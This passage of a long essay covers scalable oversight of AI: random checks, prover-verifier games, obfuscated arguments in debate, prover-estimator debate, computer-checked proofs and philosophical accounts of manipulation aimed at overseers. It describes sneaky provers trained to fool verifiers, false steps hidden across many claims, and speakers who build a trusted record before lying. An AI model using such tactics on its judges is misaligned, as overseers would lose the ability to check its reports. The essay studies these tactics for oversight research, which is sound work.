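A true claim can fail because the model gives an inadequate reply or because the person slips. If the model replies adequately with probability at least a, the chance that a true claim survives is at least

(a × c)ⁿ

Both numbers fall as n grows. Extra checks stop more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

In one of the paper's examples, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random and compares the model's replies with the original records. Because the draw is random, the model can't steer the organiser away from a conflict.

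If the schedule breaks one of the 100 requirements on the list, each random draw has a 1% chance of selecting it. If the organiser carries out 90% of the checks correctly, twenty checks could miss the conflict as much as 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reducing the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5% would take more than 300 checks. Someone with time for only twenty therefore can't audit the claim that the schedule meets every requirement, even though each check is easy.

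Small checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error. Freivalds' check tests a claimed product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. It catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one complete multiplication, giving the person the same total effort for each:

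| Review | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| One complete multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five random checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

With a limit of 5% on false acceptances and 10% on false rejections, only the five small checks qualify. This result depends on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If the complete multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would qualify too. No people took part in the study, so these figures illustrate the theory and don't measure anyone's reliability.

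The guarantee also requires c to hold when an accurate reply is presented in a way that makes it harder to check. Rhetoric can therefore matter even when the check is objective. For example, flattery or too much detail might make the organiser compare the times of two sessions carelessly, even though it can't change whether they overlap.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another, though without the random checks the theory requires. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. With a different pair of models, the questioner did better on the same exam, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. One explanation they offer is that Haiku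 lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

A type of argument is auditable for a particular judge, with a given amount of time and help, if the judge accepts most true claims (completeness) and few false ones (soundness), including false ones from a system that is trying to win. To test this, a developer needs questions with known answers and very convincing wrong arguments. Testing judges only on honest mistakes would overstate soundness.

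### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built such a supply of wrong arguments into training. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored them. Each round of the game had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
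2. They trained the prover in two roles, which it took on according to its prompt. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and began another round.

The two roles never reply to each other, and the verifier sees one solution at a time, so the game is closer to consultancy than to debate. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

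To find out whether people could check the solutions too, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The researchers then trained a model solely to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though many of the answers were right. Contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking would be most useful.

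The game avoided this. By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

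Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky role's solutions as the rounds went on, although these data come from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If the finding is right, training made honest solutions easier for people to check but also made the model better at fooling them. The verifier became harder to fool after seeing many sneaky solutions, but the contractors had no equivalent training.

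In another version, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, much as in human feedback training. The prover could raise its score while its accuracy collapsed, though this generally took longer in later rounds. Contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly across rounds, again in a flawed pilot. So the evidence that these games help people comes from training that also rewarded correctness. This is a serious limitation because the case for auditable argument concerns tasks where developers don't have the correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they didn't test this and trained on only one set of problems.

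The game also depended on the gap in ability between prover and verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they can't rule out poor tuning in either case.

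### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training the prover to write clearly may have caused the legibility tax by limiting how it could solve problems, since the solution the verifier read was also the prover's working. They propose letting one model reason without having to be legible and training another to turn the result into something people can check. This would also avoid applying training pressure to the reasoning itself, which they worry could teach a model to hide its intentions.

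Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work. In its "faithful" role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a smaller verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

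| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Separating the two jobs almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the separation may not be the only cause. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

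In their paper, "faithful" means only that the translator gives the same answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. The explanation could still have nothing to do with how the solver reached that answer. This may not matter to a judge checking whether the answer is right, but it could badly mislead one investigating why the solver behaved as it did.

A translator that always keeps the solver's answer will also defend wrong answers. During training, Kim and Lee discouraged this by using the answer key to penalize translations of wrong answers that the verifier found more convincing than average. When the system is used on new questions, the translator isn't told when the solver is wrong, so it acts as a consultant arguing for whatever answer it receives. The judge then has to rely on whatever soundness the verifier has learned and any tendency of the translator to be less convincing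 when the answer is wrong.

### Errors that nobody can find

A person can read a whole solution to a grade-school problem in 45 seconds, but a judge may have time to check only part of a longer argument. If one step of a twenty-step argument is false, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 25% chance of finding it, and needs to check nineteen to have a 95% chance. Debate relies on an opponent who knows which step is false and can point to it, so that the judge needs to check only that step.

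Debate doesn't save the judge work when an argument is obfuscated, because the opponent can't find the false step either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A computer can quickly tell that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, but may have no practical way to find its factors.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number, the product of two different primes, is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into twenty ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these twenty statements is false. Bob knows this because he has run the quick test, but he can't tell which one it is. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the range that contains the factor. Alice then splits the range he chose into twenty smaller ones, and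 Bob's chance of guessing correctly both times is 1 in 400.

In this case Bob could explain the quick test to the judge instead. In other fields, his reason for doubting the conclusion may be experience he can't set out in steps. Human debaters have produced arguments of this kind about physics problems, so the difficulty also arises outside cryptography.

The judge can't reject an argument whenever the opponent says that it must contain an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument. Rejecting arguments on the opponent's word would therefore sacrifice completeness, but accepting them unless someone finds the error would sacrifice soundness. The problem doesn't depend on rhetoric, since all twenty statements could be plain, precise and individually easy to understand.

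Requiring the debaters to write out the full argument would help if it were short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to follow a computation in a few steps, yet be unable to write it out in a form people can judge because that would take too many steps.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

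Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she gets it wrong. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. In the earlier rounds, his error is the difference between his estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it is the difference between his estimate and the person's verdict.

In the twenty-step case, Bob can reject the conclusion without identifying the false step by saying that exactly one step is false and that each has a 5% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so the step she picks is probably true, and Bob's 95% estimate that it is true is only five points off. If she hides the error again among twenty smaller steps, his next estimate is off by about a quarter of a point, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

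However, a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every step. The protocol counters this by raising the stakes in each round, so that an honest Alice can recover her losses when Bob's estimates are finally checked against a human verdict. This works well only if small doubts about the steps can't add up to a large doubt about the whole argument, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability.

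A way of splitting a claim into parts has stability ρ if the conclusion's chance of being wrong is never more than ρ times the largest chance of error in any part. In a chain of twenty steps that all have to be right, ρ is 20, because a 5% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the conclusion. For the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, when two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because overturning the majority requires a 25% doubt about each favourable study. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug claim and 8,000 for the chain.

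An honest prover can win only if it has a sufficiently stable way to split the claim and knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up. If either condition fails, the protocol may reject a true claim. It can still protect against false claims, because the estimator's guarantee needs neither condition. This trade-off is reasonable for safety, but it could make the method much less useful for arguments in which every detail matters.

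The guarantee also covers only average performance across questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. The proven bound on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with every additional part, so each split must have few parts. The theory assumes that the person's final verdict is correct, so an emotional appeal that distorts it would defeat the protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work. Their paper contains no experiments with language models.

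An earlier version of the paper shows that an argument can be legible but incorrect. Specialists could follow the argument, but its definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Proofs checked by computer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking different types of claim in different ways. Debaters could support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs and use estimates for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This would make sense because long proofs tend to have poor stability.

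Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language and proof assistant, meaning software that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a response to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) explains that a small part of the program, the kernel, does the essential checking, and that other software can check the same proof independently. Neither a confident tone nor length affects the kernel's result, although checking a very long proof requires a powerful computer.

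A formal proof checker is the closest thing available to a perfectly sound judge, though software can have bugs and Lean has had one that affected soundness. It is an unusual judge because it doesn't need to understand what a theorem means or why it is interesting. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they intended to prove.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but much weaker than the intended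 one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and in some cases the code proves an intermediate result. One paper, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

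Comparing the statements is usually easy for an expert, but not always. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of it, but understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Xena considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a badly wrong list would be very hard to prove complete.

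Even running the checker can take more computing resources than an individual reviewer has. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and finished only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The reviewer therefore relied on help from the developer whose work was under review, though anyone with a similar machine could repeat the check.

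When a computer checks a proof, people only have to read the statement and its definitions. This saves an enormous amount of reading when the proof has millions of lines, but it works only for claims that people can state formally. Advice on whether to invest in a company or approve a medical treatment may include calculations that a computer can check, but the recommendation also depends on evidence and values. Even in mathematics, Lean doesn't check the prose that tells readers which theorem the code proves, so a confident summary can mislead anyone who doesn't compare it with the code.

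## Where reasoned persuasion ends and non-rational influence begins

A ban on non-rational persuasion needs a definition that people can apply, and the one used so far leaves the smoker's case unclear. The story about his daughter's wedding might give him a reason, make him feel the force of a reason he already had, or frighten him so much that he stops thinking. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, usually as definitions of manipulation, but each gets some familiar cases wrong.

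### Accounts of manipulation

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons. Irving could still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the benefits of what he wants, or make her doubt her own judgment. People would ordinarily call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

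One suggestion is that manipulative influences bypass reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of Irving's tactics would count, because Tonya can think about her choice throughout. A looser reading covers anything non-rational that enters her deliberation, but then graphic warnings about smoking count as manipulation if they tell smokers nothing new, and so does dressing up for a job interview. Treating emotional appeals as rational avoids this result, but then the test can't identify which emotional appeals are manipulative.

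Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers an assistant that secretly aims to sell a particular product, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know what the agent is doing. He also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to be more alert, when regulators should be dealing with the manipulator.

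Noggle first argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on a detail that matters little to the choice. This account fits Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. It fits nagging less well, because nagging may wear people down without changing what they believe. Noggle's 2025 version therefore covers any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgment.

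Supporters of this account disagree about whether an attitude is faulty by the influencer's own standard or by an objective one. If the influencer's standard applies, applying the account to an AI system requires knowing what the system believes. If the standard is objective, a system that sincerely passes on a mistake might count as a manipulator.

### Google DeepMind's definition and Klenk's objection

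Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion. In their 2026 definition, rational persuasion has transparent goals and works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The listener is free to reflect, and changes their mind only if the evidence survives scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as a harm even when it fails or benefits the listener.

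This standard for rational persuasion is demanding. Even the model instructed not to deceive anyone failed to meet it, because its goal was covert. But a model that hides its goal and gives only sound evidence doesn't clearly meet the definition of manipulation either.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, puts less weight on intent. Under its definition, an output is manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making. Developers can estimate these effects by showing outputs to people, but they would have to judge whether the system acted "deliberately" to apply the later definition. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice.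 Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about his body.

Klenk objects that a test based on bypassing rationality errs in both directions. He takes bypassing to mean avoiding conscious deliberation. On that reading, the test wrongly catches testimony, because people often accept what a credible source tells them without thinking it over. It also wrongly catches mental shortcuts that work. Someone asked which of two cities is larger might pick the one they have heard of without deliberating, but the guess is reasonable as long as larger cities tend to be better known. The test also misses peer pressure and charm, which can work on someone who is thinking clearly.

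The best reply is to test whether an influence makes someone respond worse to the reasons they have, whatever mental process it uses. Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that a manipulator uses people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond poorly. Honest testimony and reliable shortcuts pass the test because they help people respond to reasons they couldn't have worked out alone. Peer pressure fails it if it leads a teenager to smoke for approval. The test handles all of Klenk's examples fairly well, but it doesn't settle which reasons matter when what is best for a person conflicts with what they value or with what is morally right. It also depends on what the influencer intends.

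Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) presents a harder case. A candidate cares only about cutting emissions and knows she would lose if she said so. She adopts whichever other policies are most popular, argues for them well, wins, and then brings in climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin supposes that the popular policies are also the right ones. The voters responded to good reasons, yet he thinks she manipulated them. Someone could answer that she withheld a reason to vote against her. If that omission is the fault, nobody could find it by examining the arguments she gave.

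Klenk instead calls influence manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. Under this definition, manipulation doesn't require an intent to deceive. He gives the example of a website owner who lets software test different designs and keep whichever sells most, even if that design works by tricking customers. Training a model on approval selects answers in much the same way. However, the definition could then cover every system trained like this, including those that give good reasons because judges approve of them, and Klenk accepts that a definition under which all generative AI is manipulative would be useless. He suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A developer could approximate this by training one copy of a model on approval and another on correctness, but only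 where the correct answers are known.

### Emotions that fit the facts

Many emotional appeals are also ways of giving reasons. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses a definition by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, in which A rationally persuades B if four things are true:

1. A gets B to adopt an attitude.
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for it.
3. B adopts it because B recognises some of those reasons.
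4. A intends all of this.

McKenna then considers a film that shows conditions on factory farms with almost no narration. It seems to give viewers moral reasons without stating any, and stating them might distract from the images. Even if the film doesn't count as rational persuasion, a viewer who changes their mind because of what it shows may be responding as rationally as someone who reads a formal argument.

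The idea that emotions can respond to facts goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Aristotle complains that appeals to pity and anger have nothing to do with the facts of a case, but later counts arousing emotion among the three kinds of proof that belong to the art of speaking. Dow (2007), in *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that the complaint is about set pieces, which a speaker could use in any trial regardless of the facts. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* quotes Aristotle's comparison of such speakers to someone who warps a ruler just before using it. The comparison suits AI oversight, which relies on a judge to measure the AI's reasoning.

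According to Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, an emotion can help justify a belief only if it represents the world as being a certain way, the person accepts that representation as true, and the emotion is itself open to justification. Fear can meet these conditions because it represents something as dangerous, and there may be good evidence of the danger.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a bridge will hold. Photographs of cracked supports may frighten the judge, and the fear is fitting if cracks like these often come before a collapse. The photographs also draw attention to something important that might be easy to miss in a table of measurements. Photographs of the children who cross the bridge every morning may be just as frightening, but they would frighten the judge even if the supports were sound. They are relevant to how much risk to accept, but not to whether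 the bridge will hold.

One practical test is to keep the appeal the same, change the facts, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The test doesn't depend on how emotional the language is. But someone who has only the text can't run it, because whether fear of crossing a bridge is fitting depends on the bridge's condition. The amount of emotion matters too. A true story about a rare side effect can make people far more afraid than a one-in-a-million risk warrants, even if some fear is fitting.

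### Trust in a speaker's record

Testimony is a problem for any rule that requires people to check what they believe. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* gives the example of an argument for lower taxes that relies on figures about economic growth. A reader who can't assess the figures has to assess the person citing them, which McKenna considers a reasonable way to evaluate an argument. He sees no general reason to trust AI systems less than people, since both make mistakes and people also lie.

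A good record can be strong evidence that a system is reliable. If a system gave wrong answers 1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A judge who has seen 300 such answers confirmed can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The judge can then accept the next answer without following its reasoning, but only if that answer is like the ones already checked.

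Gorin describes how a speaker could exploit this. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. They have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Gorin concludes that they were manipulating you from the start, even though everything they told you was true and you had good reason to trust them throughout. A ban on non-rational persuasion would not have prohibited anything they did.

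Auditable argument also depends on trust, since few judges could check a statistical analysis without relying on software or a colleague. A developer can at least prevent the system from detecting which answers will count towards its record.

### Framing and order

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. The surgeon has to use one statement, or give both and put one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, conclude that deliberately choosing a frame can't be manipulative, because the surgeon can't avoid using one.

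The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded subway car to argue that the unavoidability of some non-rational influence doesn't excuse exploiting it. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

Gorin describes a doctor who has decided not to give a very ill ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment she is demanding. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it. She decides the treatment is too risky and turns it down, not knowing that he was never going to offer it. The figure is true, relevant and easy to check, but she would have kept asking for the treatment if he had told her instead that 90% survive.

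A ban on non-rational influence can't forbid framing as such. It could forbid choosing a frame for its non-rational effect, but whether a speaker has done that depends on their motive. Framing is easier to deal with in AI oversight than in a single conversation with a doctor, because a developer can show half the judges the survival rate first and the other half the death rate first, then compare their verdicts. This doesn't remove framing's effect on any one judge, but the system no longer chooses the frame, and the developer can measure how much the frame changed the verdicts.

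Selection is harder to counter because there is no obvious opposite version to show. McKenna describes a philosopher who sets out the arguments for and against a favourite theory in plain, orderly prose, but selects them in a heavily slanted way. McKenna calls this manipulative even though it may count as rational persuasion. An impartial style can make the slant harder to notice.

### Dialectic and rhetoric

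The principle of legibility belongs to what *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia) calls the dialectical tradition. In this tradition, people who share evidence and argue well should come to agree on the truth. The rhetorical tradition studies what persuades an audience, including the speaker's character and the listener's feelings as well as the argument. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that some rhetoric helps evidence persuade people.

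Their model concerns two people who hear the same evidence but trust its source to different degrees. Once they have heard it,

difference in belief = (P(claim | source reliable) − P(claim | source unreliable)) × difference in trust

Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true if its source is reliable and 50% likely if not. Someone who thinks the source is 80% likely to be reliable gives the claim a probability of 82%, and a sceptic who puts reliability at 30% gives it 62%. If the source concedes a fair point and the sceptic's trust rises to 60%, the sceptic's probability for the claim rises to 74%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 with no new evidence about the claim itself.

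Freeborn and colleagues looked for this pattern in 3,051 discussions on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Conceding points and showing empathy were associated with changed minds, and direct challenges with unchanged ones. Logical reasoning and evidence had a small negative association with changed minds. The researchers used a language model to label the strategies and did not control for topic or reply length, so the results give only modest support to the theoretical model.

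The model also shows why the reconciliation is incomplete. Its arithmetic is the same whether or not the source deserves more trust, so a concession helps a dishonest speaker as much as an honest one. Allowing every friendly concession would let systems earn trust they hadn't justified, although banning all rhetoric would prevent some real agreement.

### Who controls the supply of arguments

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that the greater danger is who controls persuasive AI. He considers a favourable case, in which AI systems give real reasons for conclusions their owners believe, and finds nothing irrational in being persuaded by such a system. But most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and people depend on others to supply them. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, and only a few companies have the money and skills to build the leading systems.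 Those companies could decide which arguments most people hear, even if each argument is sound and everyone involved means well.

McKenna wrote when AI seemed about as persuasive as people, and he doubted it would ever become much more persuasive. The later contest in which AI systems beat champion debaters counts against that doubt. But the systems lost their advantage when they had to write shorter messages more slowly, which gives some support to his emphasis on quantity. Models that anyone can download weaken his point about cost, though a company with a very popular assistant would still reach far more people.

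If McKenna is right, testing individual arguments can't solve the problem, because an imbalance across millions of conversations doesn't appear in any one of them. Regulators could instead require balance, but he expects people to disagree about what is balanced for the same reasons they disagree about the original question. A public health chatbot that promotes a new vaccine will look fair to people who think the vaccine is safe and slanted to many who don't.

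### What a text can reveal

Developers would like to train a classifier to recognise manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues list this among the possible safeguards. Klenk doubts that it can work from text alone. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on whether there was a promise and why the speaker mentions it. Emotional words are a poor sign as well, since some emotional appeals are innocent and some manipulation is calm. The tests in this section need quite different information:

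| Question | What a judge or classifier needs |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the stated premises? | The text, and enough skill to follow it |
| Does the text contain threats, flattery or false urgency? | The text for the wording, the circumstances for whether it is justified |
| Are the quotations and figures accurate? | The text and independent sources |
| Does the emotion fit the facts? | The facts of the case |
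| Has the speaker left out something important? | The evidence the speaker could have used |
| Did the speaker choose the appeal because it reveals a reason? | The speaker's aims, or how developers trained the system |
| Did the listener change their mind because of the reasons? | The listener's state of mind |

Mitchell and Douglas's definition requires answers to the last two questions, so someone reading a transcript can't be sure that rational persuasion took place. A classifier could still flag suspicious passages for a person to investigate. But people would have to label its training examples, and Klenk notes that ordinary judgments about manipulation sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions.

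Auditability is easier to test than rationality because it concerns how many true and false claims judges accept when the answers are known. Testing it doesn't require settling what the system intended or whether fear counts as a reason. Philosophers disagree about what is rational even in fully described cases, so a test of rationality would have no comparable set of known answers.

Auditability and rational persuasion can each occur without the other. The doctor's 10% figure was auditable, but he used it to exploit a bias. A patient who accepts a diagnosis from a specialist with an excellent record is being reasonable, even if the specialist cannot set out the reasoning in steps others could check. A judge can also check every step of a proof and then approve it because the author sounds confident, not because of the argument.

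## Strict ban or weaker norm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to review its records. The system concludes that a dosing error last year gave 4,000 patients slightly too much of a drug and damaged the kidneys of 12 of them. Its report goes to a safety officer, who has to decide whether to suspend the dosing procedure. The officer also rates each report, and the developer trains the system on the ratings. One of the 12 patients, a retired bus driver, spent three weeks on dialysis after his wife found him unconscious on the kitchen floor. His story is true, and including it in the report would make the officer more likely to act.

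### Four rules for one report

Four possible rules differ on whether the system may tell the story:

- A strict ban forbids AI systems to use non-rational persuasion on anyone.
- An overseer-only ban forbids it only when a system addresses people who train, test or supervise it.
- An accurate-and-relevant rule permits emotional appeals that are both accurate and relevant.
- A sufficiency rule permits an emotional appeal only beside a checkable argument that would justify the conclusion without it.

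Anthropic has published and defended the accurate-and-relevant rule as a standard for its Claude models. The strict ban is the strongest reading of the principle of legibility, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted it. The overseer-only ban and the sufficiency rule are included to see how much of the strict ban's benefit a narrower rule could keep.

All four rules allow some facts about the bus driver. The dose he should have had, the dose he got and the three weeks of dialysis are evidence about the error, and a plain case summary would include them. The detail about the kitchen floor is not evidence about the dose or the injury. The rules differ on whether to allow details like that, and on whether the report may single out one patient at all.

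| Rule | Story in the report to the officer | Story in a letter to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ban | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Overseer-only ban | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it deceives or manipulates |
| Accurate-and-relevant rule | Allowed, if the case is typical or the report makes clear that it isn't | Allowed on the same condition |
| Sufficiency rule | Allowed, if the other evidence justifies suspension | Allowed, if the letter's other evidence justifies its advice |

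The story's accuracy also depends on the other 11 patients. If they all recovered within days, the story is true but gives a false picture of what the error usually did. The system could avoid this by summarising all 12 cases, or by choosing one at random, which would pick the bus driver's case only one time in 12. The story's relevance depends on what the officer is trying to decide. It helps show how bad the harm was, but not how many people the error harmed or whether it harmed anyone.

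The sufficiency rule needs a way to tell whether the argument was enough. The hospital could have the officer read the argument, record a decision and rate the report, and only then see the story. If training uses only that first rating, the story can't increase the system's reward. Putting the argument and the story on the same page would be simpler, but the officer might not be able to say which one persuaded them.

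### The case for a strict ban

In oversight, the judge usually doesn't know what the truth is. The officer relies on the system because nobody at the hospital has time to go through 4,000 records. The usual defence of emotional appeals, that they can serve the truth, assumes that somebody does know it. An exception for true conclusions would in practice cover whatever the system had concluded, and the system itself would decide when to use it.

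Kidneys sometimes fail without any dosing error, so the officer in the dosing case needs to know the normal rate of this kind of damage. If 3 of 4,000 similar patients would normally suffer it, the probability of 12 or more cases by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. If 10 would, the probability is about 30%, and the extra dose may have done no harm. The normal rate can be given in one sentence, and it helps the officer tell these situations apart, which the bus driver's story can't do because it is the same in both.

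A supporter of the accurate-and-relevant rule could answer that the rule requires people to check only the appeal, not the conclusion. That is an advantage, since the officer can easily confirm that the bus driver had dialysis. But the driver's story is relevant to the decision only if the extra dose caused his illness, which is part of what the officer is trying to find out.

Training is another reason for a ban. As in the earlier approval-rate example, if reports with stories get higher ratings, training on those ratings would make stories more common in mistaken reports too. Allowing stories only for true conclusions wouldn't prevent this, because the ratings don't record which conclusions were true.

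Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave. They generally prefer to train good judgment, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they think clear rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

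Speech to overseers fits the first two circumstances well. A mistaken verdict can affect every copy of a model, and the overseer is trying to check the system's judgment. The concern about manipulation applies in a different form. If a system may use emotional appeals whenever it considers them fair, training will reward it for considering them fair. Askell and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about emotional appeals, but they apply similar reasoning to oversight in general. They want the model not to undermine oversight even when the model is confident that it is right.

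They also advise care with narrow rules, because they think teaching a model one specific behaviour can change its broader character. For example, a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up might teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Similarly, a model trained never to upset an overseer might learn to leave out upsetting facts. That would be much worse for the hospital than an occasional sad story, so a ban would have to make clear that it restricts only how the model reports bad news.

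### Rhetoric as a warning sign

A ban could also make rhetoric informative. If nearly every system uses it, seeing it tells an overseer very little. The figures below are assumptions, and they start from even odds that a system is dishonest:

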